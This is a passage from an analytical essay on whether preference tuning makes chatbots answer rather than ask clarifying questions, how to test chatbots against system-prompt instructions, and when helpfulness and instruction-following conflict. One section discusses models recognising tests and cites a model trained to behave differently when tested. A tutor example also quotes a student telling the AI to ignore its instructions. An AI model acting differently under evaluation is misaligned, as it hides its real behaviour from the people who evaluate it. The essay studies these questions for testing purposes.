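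The usual way of collecting preferences fits the first premise. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, describe how annotators read a conversation and rank candidates for the chatbot's next message. This makes a clarifying question hard to judge, because annotators compare it with a finished answer without seeing the better answer it would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that this is why chatbots presume one reading of a request, but they call the idea speculation.

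Preference tuning's focus on single responses comes from how developers collect judgements, not from the algorithms. RLHF and DPO can both use judgements that take later turns into account, although *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) describes them as methods that optimise single-turn responses. We can't tell from public datasets how companies with closed models collect their own data.

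Raters who saw the whole conversation might well favour questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves, and used the replies in its recommendation. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week. Developers who trained on satisfaction with whole conversations could remove a bias against questions but still reward questions that don't make the answer more accurate.

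### Answers against questions

Language models used as judges do seem to give lower scores to replies that ask clarifying questions. In *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model scored replies to underspecified requests out of 10, giving an average of 8.48 to replies that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. The higher-scoring replies didn't settle on one reading, so this result doesn't show that the model prefers guessing. The researchers also examined WildBench, a benchmark that uses real user requests and a language model as judge, and found six underspecified requests to which one chatbot had replied with a question. The question lost in five of them, but the sample is very small and came from the 50 requests that seemed most likely to divide people.

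People's preferences are less uniform. In two human-labelled datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed over which reply was better in 39% and 24% of pairs respectively. Among the disagreements that researchers examined by hand, the amount of detail played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and an underspecified request in 20% and 22%. In one pair, the user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply was 356 words long, while the other used 53 words to say that it depends on personal taste. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a similar difference between people and models. On SciArena, a set of judgements about answers to scientific questions, every model judge had a length bias, while people showed no reliable preference about length.

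Developers now often use models as judges, so the second premise may fit recent training data better than the older data that people labelled. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for a bias against questions in UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic preferences. They found a question in 13.77% of preferred responses and 18.35% of rejected ones. (The paper also gives 18.35% for the whole dataset, so one of the figures may be a slip.)

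These percentages imply that responses containing a question are at a moderate disadvantage. If questions occur independently in the two responses, only the preferred response has one in 11.2% of pairs, and only the rejected response has one in 15.8%. The response with the question is rejected in about 58% of these cases. But the count includes every kind of question, even an offer of more help at the end of a full answer, so it doesn't measure how often an answer is preferred to a question.

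### What reward models learn

Reward models learn what most raters prefer, but their scores are a poor guide to how many raters disagree. Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when raters are split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a small gap in scores could identify the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. For six ordinary reward models, this method did slightly worse than chance, scoring 0.40 to 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

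One possible reason is that developers often settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, which records a three-to-two split the same way as a unanimous one. It can't be the whole reason, because the researchers got similar results when they trained reward models on every individual vote. A chatbot tuned with such a reward model could learn to suit the majority on questions where many people want something else.

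There is little evidence that reward models specifically favour direct answers over clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi used Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, to choose among candidate clarifying questions, then used DPO to tune three small models on those choices. On a 100-point measure of how well the final answers matched the expected ones, Llama 2 rose from 25.9 to 28.3 and Gemma from 28.8 to 29.5, while Llama 3 fell from 31.5 to 30.9. Choosing questions by whether they led to the right answer worked better for all three. Starling's scores were therefore a poor guide to which question would help, but the experiment did not use them to compare questions with direct answers.

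### Length bias

The evidence for a preference for longer replies is much stronger. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), studies since the first uses of RLHF on language models have found that reward models favour longer replies regardless of quality. Longer replies are also over-represented among the preferred ones in training data. A clarifying question or "I don't know" is usually short, so a reward model with this bias would put both at a disadvantage. It would also favour additions like the pension chatbot's advice about other pensions.

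Length isn't always a fault, however. When researchers reduced the link between length and reward, their reward models became less accurate overall. The models' failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators had good reason to favour the longer response.

Newer reward models don't all share the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on answers to school mathematics problems, changing how wordy the answers were without changing whether they were correct. An older model, DeBERTa, rewarded wordiness, while some state-of-the-art models penalised it. A chatbot tuned with one of those might say too little.

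### From a moderate preference to a strong habit

The formula for the ideal tuned model shows how optimisation can amplify a preference. Dividing the probability of answering by the probability of asking gives the odds of answering:

π*(answer) / π*(ask) = [π_ref(answer) / π_ref(ask)] · exp((r_answer − r_ask)/β)

If 70% of raters prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of answering directly by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. A model that asked a clarifying question 99% of the time before tuning would answer directly 98% of the time afterward.

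A majority vote makes the effect stronger. If three raters judge each pair independently, the direct answer wins the vote 78% of the time instead of 70%. The reward gap rises to 1.29, and the odds of answering increase about 400,000-fold.

These numbers are invented, and real training stops well short of this optimum. The result depends heavily on β and the size of the majority. With β at 1, a 70% preference would multiply the odds by only 2.3. With β at 0.1, the 58% estimate from UltraFeedback would multiply them by about 30.

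Experiments confirm the amplification, though on a smaller scale. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's replies on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. An adjusted method raised the model's score on the same benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 with replies averaging 1,178 tokens, so chat quality could improve without much longer replies.

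Preference tuning can also amplify a preference for not answering. *It Depends* (2025) tested a model on requests with an ambiguous reference, such as an "it" that could refer to more than one thing. Before tuning, the model tried to answer in 91.78% of cases, and only 13.46% of its responses were appropriate. After DPO on suitable preferences, 96.45% were appropriate, and attempts to answer no longer dominated. The task was narrow, but the result supports the formula's implication that the preference data determine the direction of the change.

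### The main controlled experiment

Shaikh and colleagues provide the main controlled evidence that preference tuning makes chatbots presume too much. They studied three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. They gave a model the human conversation up to each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and generated messages.

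The paper reports that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act than people's messages, although averaging the reductions in its table gives about 73%. The gap varied widely by setting. In emotional support, GPT-3.5 asked a follow-up question in 10.8% of its messages, compared with 27.9% for people, but in English lessons the two rates were almost the same.

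To look for the cause, the team trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and saved ten versions of it during supervised fine-tuning and ten during DPO on UltraFeedback. For each version, they used Cohen's κ to measure how closely the model agreed with people on when to use grounding acts. Agreement showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but fell during DPO. The correlations between training progress and agreement were −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions, where −1 would mean a perfectly steady decline.

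The team also evaluated versions of Llama 7B that had gone through tuning on human feedback. The table compares both models on the emotional support conversations, with κ multiplied by 100:

| Model and grounding act | Share of messages, before → after DPO | Agreement with people, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, follow-up questions | 20.03% → 15.99% | 18.48 → 15.25 |
| Mistral, acknowledgements | 12.08% → 19.11% | 26.92 → 19.33 |
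| Mistral, clarifying questions | 0.47% → 0.93% | 12.39 → 9.79 |
| Llama, follow-up questions | 15.21% → 11.21% | 19.12 → 12.13 |
| Llama, acknowledgements | 16.73% → 16.11% | 28.56 → 18.23 |
| Llama, clarifying questions | 2.24% → 2.11% | 14.44 → 5.19 |

Preference tuning affected the timing of the acts more consistently than their frequency. Agreement on timing fell in every row, but Mistral's acknowledgements and clarifying questions became more common after DPO. The paper nonetheless concludes that preference tuning reduced grounding acts regardless of the model. Pairs of therapists who independently wrote the next message scored only about 36, 29 and 48 for the three acts, so perfect timing isn't a realistic standard.

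The changes in frequency were also far smaller than in the invented calculation. Mistral's odds of asking a follow-up question fell by about a quarter. Clarifying questions were already rare before DPO began, at 0.47% of its messages compared with 3.05% for people, so preference tuning can't have made them rare.

The correlations come from ten versions from a single training run, and each version builds on the one before. DPO also started from the version with the highest agreement. Part of that version's lead may have been luck, which would exaggerate the fall that followed. UltraFeedback's synthetic preferences can't show what human raters want, though the Llama results suggest that human feedback has a similar effect on timing.

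All the models tested are now old. The prompt gave them a role, such as a therapist, but didn't tell them to ask questions, so the experiment tested their default behaviour, not whether they disobey explicit instructions. Andukuri and colleagues cite the experiment as a finding about RLHF in general, but they don't test the cause themselves.

### Later models, stage by stage

Some developers now publish a model as it stood after each stage of training, so researchers can compare the stages. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, using their collection of questions that models should decline to answer. For most kinds of question, abstention improved during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The main exception was questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, for which abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began. The researchers suggest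 that the example conversations used for fine-tuning contained too few such questions.

In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), DPO made the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 refuse more often than it had after supervised fine-tuning. The model also made more claims that sources supported, so it wasn't simply producing less.

These studies rule out the general claim that preference tuning makes models answer when they shouldn't. They don't contradict the experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, because knowing when to decline a factual question differs from knowing when to ask a distressed person for more detail.

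### When an instruction opposes the habit

The fifth premise doesn't follow from the other four. In the formula, the prompt x includes the system prompt, so a reward model can score the same answer highly under one set of instructions and poorly under another. If raters marked down replies that broke limits like the pension scheme's, preference tuning would teach the chatbot to respect those limits. Whether the habit persists depends on how often such instructions appear in the preference data and how raters score replies that break them.

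In a test that bears indirectly on this question, Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a system prompt telling it to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and to acknowledge what people said. In emotional support, follow-up questions rose from 10.76% to 42.32% of messages, well above the human rate. Clarifying questions rose only from zero to 1.16%, and their timing matched people's no better than chance. The instruction was enough to overcome the model's habit of not asking follow-up questions, but not to teach it when to seek clarification.

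Camassa and Shiller (2026) compared stages of training in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. They opened each conversation with an instruction, such as to translate every question into Russian. They then inserted between 1 and 50 earlier replies that broke it, for example by translating into French, and checked what the model did next. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 32B followed the instruction in 4% of these tests. After DPO, it did so in 11% of tests when the instruction called for a fixed phrase and 22% when it called for a full response. With only one contrary reply, DPO raised the rate for full responses from 30% to 94%.

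DPO therefore made this model more obedient, which counts against the fifth premise. The result from Mu and colleagues also counts against it. But Camassa and Shiller put their instruction in the user's message instead of the system prompt, and they told the model to produce a different kind of output rather than to ask a question or stay silent.

Some of the study's other results fit the premise better, because they suggest that tendencies from training can make a model less likely to follow an instruction. When told to repeat a fixed phrase, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time if the phrase was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, but only 6% of the time if it was false or expressed a dislike of being helpful. The average difference across the 13 models was 12 percentage points, and several models showed none. Eagerness to answer could have the same effect, but the study didn't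 test that.

### Other explanations

Imitation is the strongest rival explanation for the lack of clarifying questions. In UltraChat, the dataset Shaikh and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning, the assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.83% of conversations. In their Llama model, clarifying questions fell from 3.01% of messages to 2.24% during supervised fine-tuning and then only to 2.11% during DPO. Agreement with people on when to ask stayed at about 14 during supervised fine-tuning and fell to about 5 during DPO. Questions were rare enough that a few messages could change these figures, but in this model imitation seems to have made questions rarer and preference tuning seems to have worsened their timing.

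Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive to guess, which explains failures to abstain better than preference tuning does. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention worsened in Tülu 3's last training stage, which used no preference judgements, only reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to tasks a program can check.

Models also copy their earlier replies, even when this breaks an instruction. In Camassa and Shiller's tests with fixed phrases, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49% and Qwen3 235B 1%. One reasoning model inferred from the earlier French replies that the user must have meant French. Copying could explain why the human resources assistant in *OffTopicEval* refused far fewer out-of-scope questions after answering one. It can't explain the first lapse in a conversation, such as the pension chatbot's, which came in its first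 reply.

Developers may also simply want chatbots that answer quickly. Models differ widely in how often they ask questions, which suggests that companies have some control over this. But a company could use preference tuning to get quick answers, by telling raters to reward them, so preference tuning could still be the cause. The behaviour would then come from the company's instructions rather than the raters' tastes.

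Finally, a model may not be able to tell when a question is needed. Su and Cardie found that models often labelled questions ambiguous and still answered them, but the labels were unreliable. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained Llama 2 7B to choose between asking and answering. Its choices matched annotators' ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The model is small and old, so the result may not apply to current chatbots. Weak capability also doesn't easily explain why newer models recognise an ambiguity but don't mention it in their answers.

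### How far the argument holds

The first premise describes the usual public datasets well. The evidence for the second is moderate when language models are the judges and weaker when people are. Reward models clearly learn majority preferences and have often learned to favour length, but there is little direct evidence that they rank answers above questions. The fourth premise holds mathematically, and the growth in reply length shows amplification in practice, though the direction and size of the effect depend on the data and the training method. Preference tuning therefore probably contributes to long replies and badly timed questions, but it isn't the only cause of over-answering and sometimes reduces it.

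The fifth premise has the least direct evidence. A proper test would compare the same model before and after preference tuning, under system prompts that tell it to ask a question or withhold an answer. If the model followed these prompts less often after tuning but could still follow other instructions, that would support the premise.

Evidence that preference tuning causes chatbots to presume a particular reader is just as scarce. Raters may judge whether a reply suits them, which would teach the chatbot to write for someone like the typical rater. In *Diverging Preferences*, about 10% of the disagreements involved replies that assumed different levels of expertise, so raters do differ on how much expertise a reply should assume. But none of these experiments compared the readers a model presumed before and after preference tuning. Preference tuning may also leave existing assumptions in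 place, because if both replies in a comparison presume an American adult, choosing between them doesn't train the model to stop.

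## How to test a chatbot for these behaviours

To find out whether a chatbot presumes too much despite its instructions, a tester has to vary the instructions and the user's message separately. The example is again the pension scheme, with invented results.

### Four sets of replies

The tester writes a system prompt containing the pension scheme's rules: members who retire can draw a pension from 60, and members who leave within two years can get their contributions back immediately. A second version adds an instruction: "Do not assume anything about the member. If the answer depends on something they haven't said, ask."

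The tester then writes 100 complete queries, such as "I'm leaving after six months. When can I take my money out?", and removes one detail from each to make 100 incomplete ones. The chatbot answers every query under both prompts, each time in a new conversation, which gives four sets of 100 replies.

When a test shortens a request, the detail it removes has to matter. Pu and colleagues checked this by having agents attempt each shortened task. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if agents consistently failed without the detail, and separated such gaps from "divergent" and "benign" ones. The shortened queries should also resemble what people write. Wen and colleagues had a model shorten queries that people had clarified, then paired each result with the person's own first attempt. When they asked GPT-4o which of the two was machine-written, it was right 58% of the time in one run and 54%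 in another, only slightly better than guessing.

A reply presumes if it relies on the missing detail without asking for it or covering the alternatives. A stated assumption also counts, because the instruction forbids assuming, but the tester should record it separately, since the user can correct it. Suppose the results are:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete queries: reply presumes | 90% | 40% |
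| Complete queries: reply asks a needless question | 2% | 12% |

### The gain and the cost

The instruction reduces presuming by 50 percentage points. Another 100 queries would give a somewhat different figure, and a 95% interval shows how large the uncertainty is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n is the number of replies used to calculate each. With rates of 0.9 and 0.4 and 100 replies each, the square root is 0.057, so the interval is 50 ± 11 points. The same formula gives an increase of 10 ± 7 points in needless questions. The formula treats the two sets of replies as independent, but both sets answer the same queries, so comparing them pair by pair would usually be a little more precise. Neither method accounts for how the chatbot might behave differently for a bank or a hospital.

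The tester needs to report both figures, because a chatbot that answered every message with a question would never presume but would be useless. The instruction's value also depends on how common incomplete queries are. If they make up 23% of messages, roughly the share that Herlihy and colleagues found in one collection, the instruction prevents 115 presumptions per 1,000 messages and adds 77 needless questions. If they make up 5%, it prevents 25 and adds 95. The two counts are equal when one message in six is incomplete, although a wrong presumption usually does more harm than a needless question. A single combined score, such as the harmonic mean in *OffTopicEval*, would not show this trade-off.

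### Finding the reason for a failure

Even with the instruction, the chatbot makes assumptions in 40 of its 100 replies to incomplete queries. It may have failed to detect the missing fact, or detected it and answered anyway. To find out which, the tester starts a new conversation for each of the 40 queries and asks, "Which facts about the member does the answer depend on?" If the chatbot names the missing fact for 30 of them, it may have detected the gap but answered anyway in up to 30 of the original replies. The true number could be lower, because the question may have prompted the chatbot to look for a gap.

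The tester should also ask the chatbot the same question about complete queries, to see how often it asks for facts that it already has or doesn't need. The incomplete queries should cover several kinds of gap, because a chatbot that handles one kind well could miss another. Su and Cardie found that models attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to unclear scope much less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear in scope, because the answer could be a continent or a single battle.

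A result may also depend on the exact wording of the instruction, and wording that works with one model can fail with another, so the tester should try several versions and report the range. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether conversations came from tests, and found that questions chosen for one model sometimes did little better than chance with others. Another version of the prompt should contain an unrelated instruction of the same length, to check whether extra text alone changes the replies.

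The test should include some queries that call for an immediate answer. The complete queries do, but they are longer than the incomplete ones, so a chatbot could do well by asking a clarifying question whenever a message is short. To rule this out, the tester can add short queries that need no clarification, such as "What is the scheme's phone number?", and queries that leave out an irrelevant detail, such as the member's country when the rule is the same everywhere.

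### Before and after preference tuning

To test whether preference tuning causes the behaviour, the tester runs all four sets on the same model before and after tuning. For example, before tuning, a model might presume in 70% of replies to incomplete queries without the instruction and 30% with it, so the instruction cuts the rate by 40 points. If the rates after tuning are 90% and 40%, the instruction cuts the rate by 50 points. Tuning would then have made the model presume more by default, with no sign that it made the instruction less effective. If the instruction instead cut the rate by only 10 points after tuning, that would support the claim that tuning creates a habit that resists instructions.

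Comparing two gains takes more data than measuring one, because all four rates add uncertainty. With 100 replies in each set, the 10-point difference between the gains has an interval of ±17 points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 in each, the interval shrinks to about ±8.5. The tester also needs a comparison model given the same amount of further training without preference judgements, since any extra training could change the replies. Testing an unrelated instruction, such as always giving the scheme's phone number, would show whether the model had become less likely to follow instructions in general.

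### Several turns

A chatbot may ask the right question at first and start presuming later. It may also make an early assumption that affects everything that follows. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that such an assumption may become visible only in the final answer, if at all. Scorers should therefore record the turn in which an assumption first appears.

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can fail to follow a system prompt. In a constraint violation, the model breaks a rule, for example by writing seven sentences when the limit is three. In an instruction misjudgement, it obeys a user who contradicts the system prompt. In multi-turn instability, it follows the rules at first and breaks them later.

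*SysBench* contains 500 system prompts, each with five user messages, and scores models on three measures. The first is the share of relevant rules that the model follows, and the second is the share of replies that follow all of them. The third is the average share of a conversation that comes before the first reply that breaks a rule. If the pension chatbot broke a rule only in the third of five replies, it would score 80% on the second measure and 40% on the third. GPT-4o scored 87.1%, 76.4% and 54.4% on the three measures.

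Qin and colleagues tested for misjudged instructions by comparing replies to user messages that fit the system prompt with replies to messages that contradicted it. GPT-4o followed all the rules in 77.8% of replies when the message fit the prompt and 71.4% when it contradicted the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's rates were almost identical, and Qwen2-7B's were 29.3% and 18.6%. Conflict between the user's message and the system prompt therefore explains only a small part of GPT-4o's failures.

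The third score can fall as conversations get longer even if the model's replies don't get worse, because each turn is another chance to fail. GPT-4o kept every rule through all five turns in about 32% of conversations. If each reply had an independent 76.4% chance of passing, the figure would be 0.764⁵, or 26%. Its replies may have got worse, since 83% of first replies passed compared with an average of 75% for later ones, but the later messages were also different. A better test for the pension chatbot would put the same incomplete query first in some conversations and fifth in others.

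Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. When Qin and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with correct ones, later replies improved, mainly in conversations where each message built on the last. The models date from 2024, so their scores matter less now than the method.

### Simulated users

Longer test conversations need someone to answer the chatbot's questions, and testers often use another language model to simulate the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to supply details early. When GPT-4o simulated the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

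This fault is especially damaging here because the test depends on a missing detail, and a simulated member who volunteers it spoils the test. The tester should write the opening message and let the simulator reveal the detail only when the chatbot asks for it. Telling a simulator to act more like a person may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, some habits became more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

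Simulators also represent some users worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English. Simulators can still be useful for ranking chatbots. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which they ranked assistants much as people did, though only on mathematics tutoring and document writing. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking and main conclusions hold.

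### Asking at the right moment

A chatbot can ask questions as often as people do and still ask them at the wrong times. Suppose a human adviser asks a question at 10 of 100 points, and a chatbot asks at 10 different points. They agree on the 80 points where neither asks. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = −0.11. If 8 of the chatbot's 10 questions had matched the adviser's, κ would be 0.78.

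Shaikh and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 29.35% of its emotional support messages, close to the human rate of 27.87%. But on a scale where perfect agreement is 100, its agreement with people on when to ask was only 22, compared with 36 between people. People are an imperfect standard, however. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) argues that their decisions to ask for clarification vary too much for a model to learn easily from examples. The four-set test avoids this problem because the tester knows which queries lack a detail.

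A question such as "Could you tell me more?" should count only if it is likely to produce the missing fact. In the office tasks that Gulati and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in fewer sessions than GPT-5.2 but succeeded in 11% of them, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. The researchers suggest that better questions may explain the difference, though the models differ in many other ways.

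### Criteria and human labels

Scorers need written yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the reply depend on a fact the member did not give?" and "Does it ask for that fact?" They also need a label for replies that cover every possibility at excessive length. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) reports that assistants regularly give such replies instead of asking for clarification. Scorers don't need to judge the three-sentence limit, because a program can count sentences.

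The choice of criteria can matter more than the choice of judge. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared two checklists for marking reports, where a report had to pass every check. Handwritten checks passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, depending on the model that applied them, and generated checks passed 0% to 4.2%. Long checklists can fail many good replies even when each check is rarely wrong. If each of 12 checks independently fails a good reply 10% of the time, only 28% of good replies pass them all. With scores from 1 to 5, the result can depend on the pass mark. One judge passed 95.8% of reports that had missed a finding when the pass mark was 3, 58.3% when it was 4 and none when it was 5.

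Labels that follow from other labels are best computed by a program rather than assigned by a judge model. Su and Cardie's judge model marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as asking for clarification and none as refusing. By those labels, at least 99.2% of the replies contained only an answer, but the judge marked only 91.7% as answer-only.

Two people should label a sample from each of the four sets without knowing which system prompt the chatbot had. Raw agreement is a poor check when a label is rare. Without the instruction, only 2 of the 100 replies to complete queries contain a needless question, so a judge that never reported one would agree with people 98% of the time but have a κ of zero.

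Even moderate judging errors distort the result. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of the replies that presume and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true rates of presuming in two sets of replies were 90% and 40%, it would report 82% and 42%, so the gain would appear to be 40 points instead of 50. If the judge's error rates differ between the sets, it could even report a gain that doesn't exist.

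### Faults of model judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judge models with people on pairs of chatbot replies. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 84.8% of the time, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.49. The researchers attribute such gaps to chance agreement, but the rate they give, about a third, would lower 84.8% only to a κ of 0.77. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ appears to include them, which may account for the rest of the gap. Testers should calculate both figures from the same pairs.

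A model that judges chatbot replies can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its own verdicts, but its choice between two replies depended strongly on the order in which they appeared. Judges that score one reply at a time avoid this bias, and those that compare two should be given the pair in both orders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that taking a majority vote among several judges helps less than it might seem to, because they often make the same mistakes.

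A judge may also favour models from its own family. In *SysBench*, GPT-4o agreed with people on 218 of 224 checks, but all the replies in that sample came from GPT-4o. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged instead, Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 85.0% to 86.7%, level with GPT-4o's. Using judges from two companies would reveal such differences.

The evidence on whether model judges favour longer answers is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), model judges ranked medical answers 1.31 places higher on average for each doubling of length, but longer answers may contain more of what the question requires. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, yet one model family that wrote 2.3 times as much as another had almost the same average score (0.868 against 0.875). Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length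 and verdicts.

Adding text with no new information to an answer gives a cleaner test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* did this and found that stronger judges were less biased, but still had some bias. Someone testing the pension chatbot could add two harmless sentences to 50 replies and check whether the judge still gives the same labels for presuming and asking.

### Models that recognise tests

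A chatbot might follow its instructions more carefully when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues showed 746 conversations to 12 models, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

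These scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently in one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities, and that reasoning models behave much the same when they remark that they are being tested. But the risk is real. The paper also cites a model that researchers deliberately trained to behave differently in tests.

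A hundred tidy pension queries may look like a test to the chatbot, so the tester should include real messages from members who have agreed to this use. The tester can also ask the chatbot, in a separate conversation, how much each query looks like a test. If the chatbot assumes too much in 20% of replies to the queries that look most like a test and 60% of replies to those that look least like one, the overall rate probably understates how often it does so with real members, unless the two groups of queries also differ in difficulty.

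## When being helpful and following instructions conflict

A test can measure how often a chatbot breaks an instruction, but someone still has to judge whether following the instruction would have been better. That is easy in the pension example, because the user wanted the right date and the scheme's instructions would have helped the chatbot give it. It is harder when a pupil asks a tutor for an answer that the school told it to withhold, or when the user is someone the operator never imagined. "Helpful" has several meanings, so the choice people often describe in such cases, between helpfulness and obedience, depends on which meaning they use.

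### Four meanings of "helpful"

A reply can be helpful in that the user immediately approves of it. It can give the user what they want now, such as a finished homework problem or a correct withdrawal date. It can serve the user's long-term interests, such as passing the exam or still having a pension at 80. It can also serve the operator's purpose in deploying the chatbot.

Users may approve of a reply that doesn't give them what they want at the time, and this happens more often than one might expect. A member who wants to know when they can take their money may be pleased to read "You can take your money at 55" and learn only months later that the scheme pays from 60. Preference data mostly records approval, since raters choose between replies before anyone has acted on them.

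Speed can create the same gap. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. Users notice a wait, but they usually can't tell whether a longer one would have produced a better answer. OpenAI runs experiments to balance speed against quality, which suggests that it doesn't treat the preference for speed as decisive.

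The table takes three invented instructions and shows whether following each would be helpful in each sense:

| Instruction | Approved of at once | Present want | Longer interest | Operator's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension chatbot: ask if the question is incomplete | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| School tutor: don't reveal the solution | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pension chatbot: don't mention that members can transfer out for free | Probably | No | No | Yes |

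In the case of the clarifying question, only a chatbot that sought instant approval would have a reason to disobey. The tutor's instruction involves a conflict between what the pupil wants now and what the pupil will need later. With the instruction about transfers, the conflict is between the operator and the user, and users are least likely to complain about this one because they don't know the missing information exists. So it makes little sense to ask how much helpfulness a chatbot gives up by following its instructions without first saying which kind of helpfulness is meant.

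### What a tutor gains by withholding the answer

Tutoring is a good test case because researchers can measure a pupil's success both during practice and later. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly a thousand secondary-school students. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a guarded version of the same model that guided them with questions and hints, and some with no chatbot. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored higher during practice, but on a later exam without it they scored lower than students who had never had it. Students with the guarded version also scored higher during practice, and they did not do worse on the exam.

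The ordinary chatbot therefore gave students what they wanted at the time but harmed their long-term interests. Because Bastani and colleagues assigned students at random, differences in ability or motivation are unlikely to explain the result. The guarded version's practice scores show that withholding answers didn't cancel the short-term benefit. The guarded version also removed the loss in learning, but the result as Pisan reports it doesn't show that its users learned more than students who practised alone. The usual explanation for the loss is that students let the ordinary chatbot do their planning and checking. The exam scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

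Students' approval would be a poor guide for designing such a tutor. Pisan cites a classroom assistant that never showed students the code for a solution, only outlines and comments on their own work. Its users consistently wanted more direct help than was good for them. If a developer tuned a tutor on students' ratings, it would probably learn to give away answers. Many tutor models already do this under pressure.

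A tutor can help in many ways without giving the solution. Pisan's own tutor, for university programming courses, has eight levels of help. At the lowest level, it only encourages the student. The next six levels are restating the problem, pointing to the relevant concept, asking a leading question about the next step, describing the approach in words, working through a different problem, and outlining the code with the key lines left blank. Only the highest level gives the full solution.

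The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes an example of this conflict. A developer has told an AI tutor not to give a school student the solution to a problem about a garden with an area of 40 square metres that is 3 metres longer than it is wide. The student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem step by step. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the tutor offers to solve it together and asks how to turn the description into an equation. If the student gets as far as w(w + 3) = 40, the tutor can ask which two numbers that differ by 3 multiply to 40. This gives the student a good deal of help in finding 5 and 8 while still following the developer's instruction.

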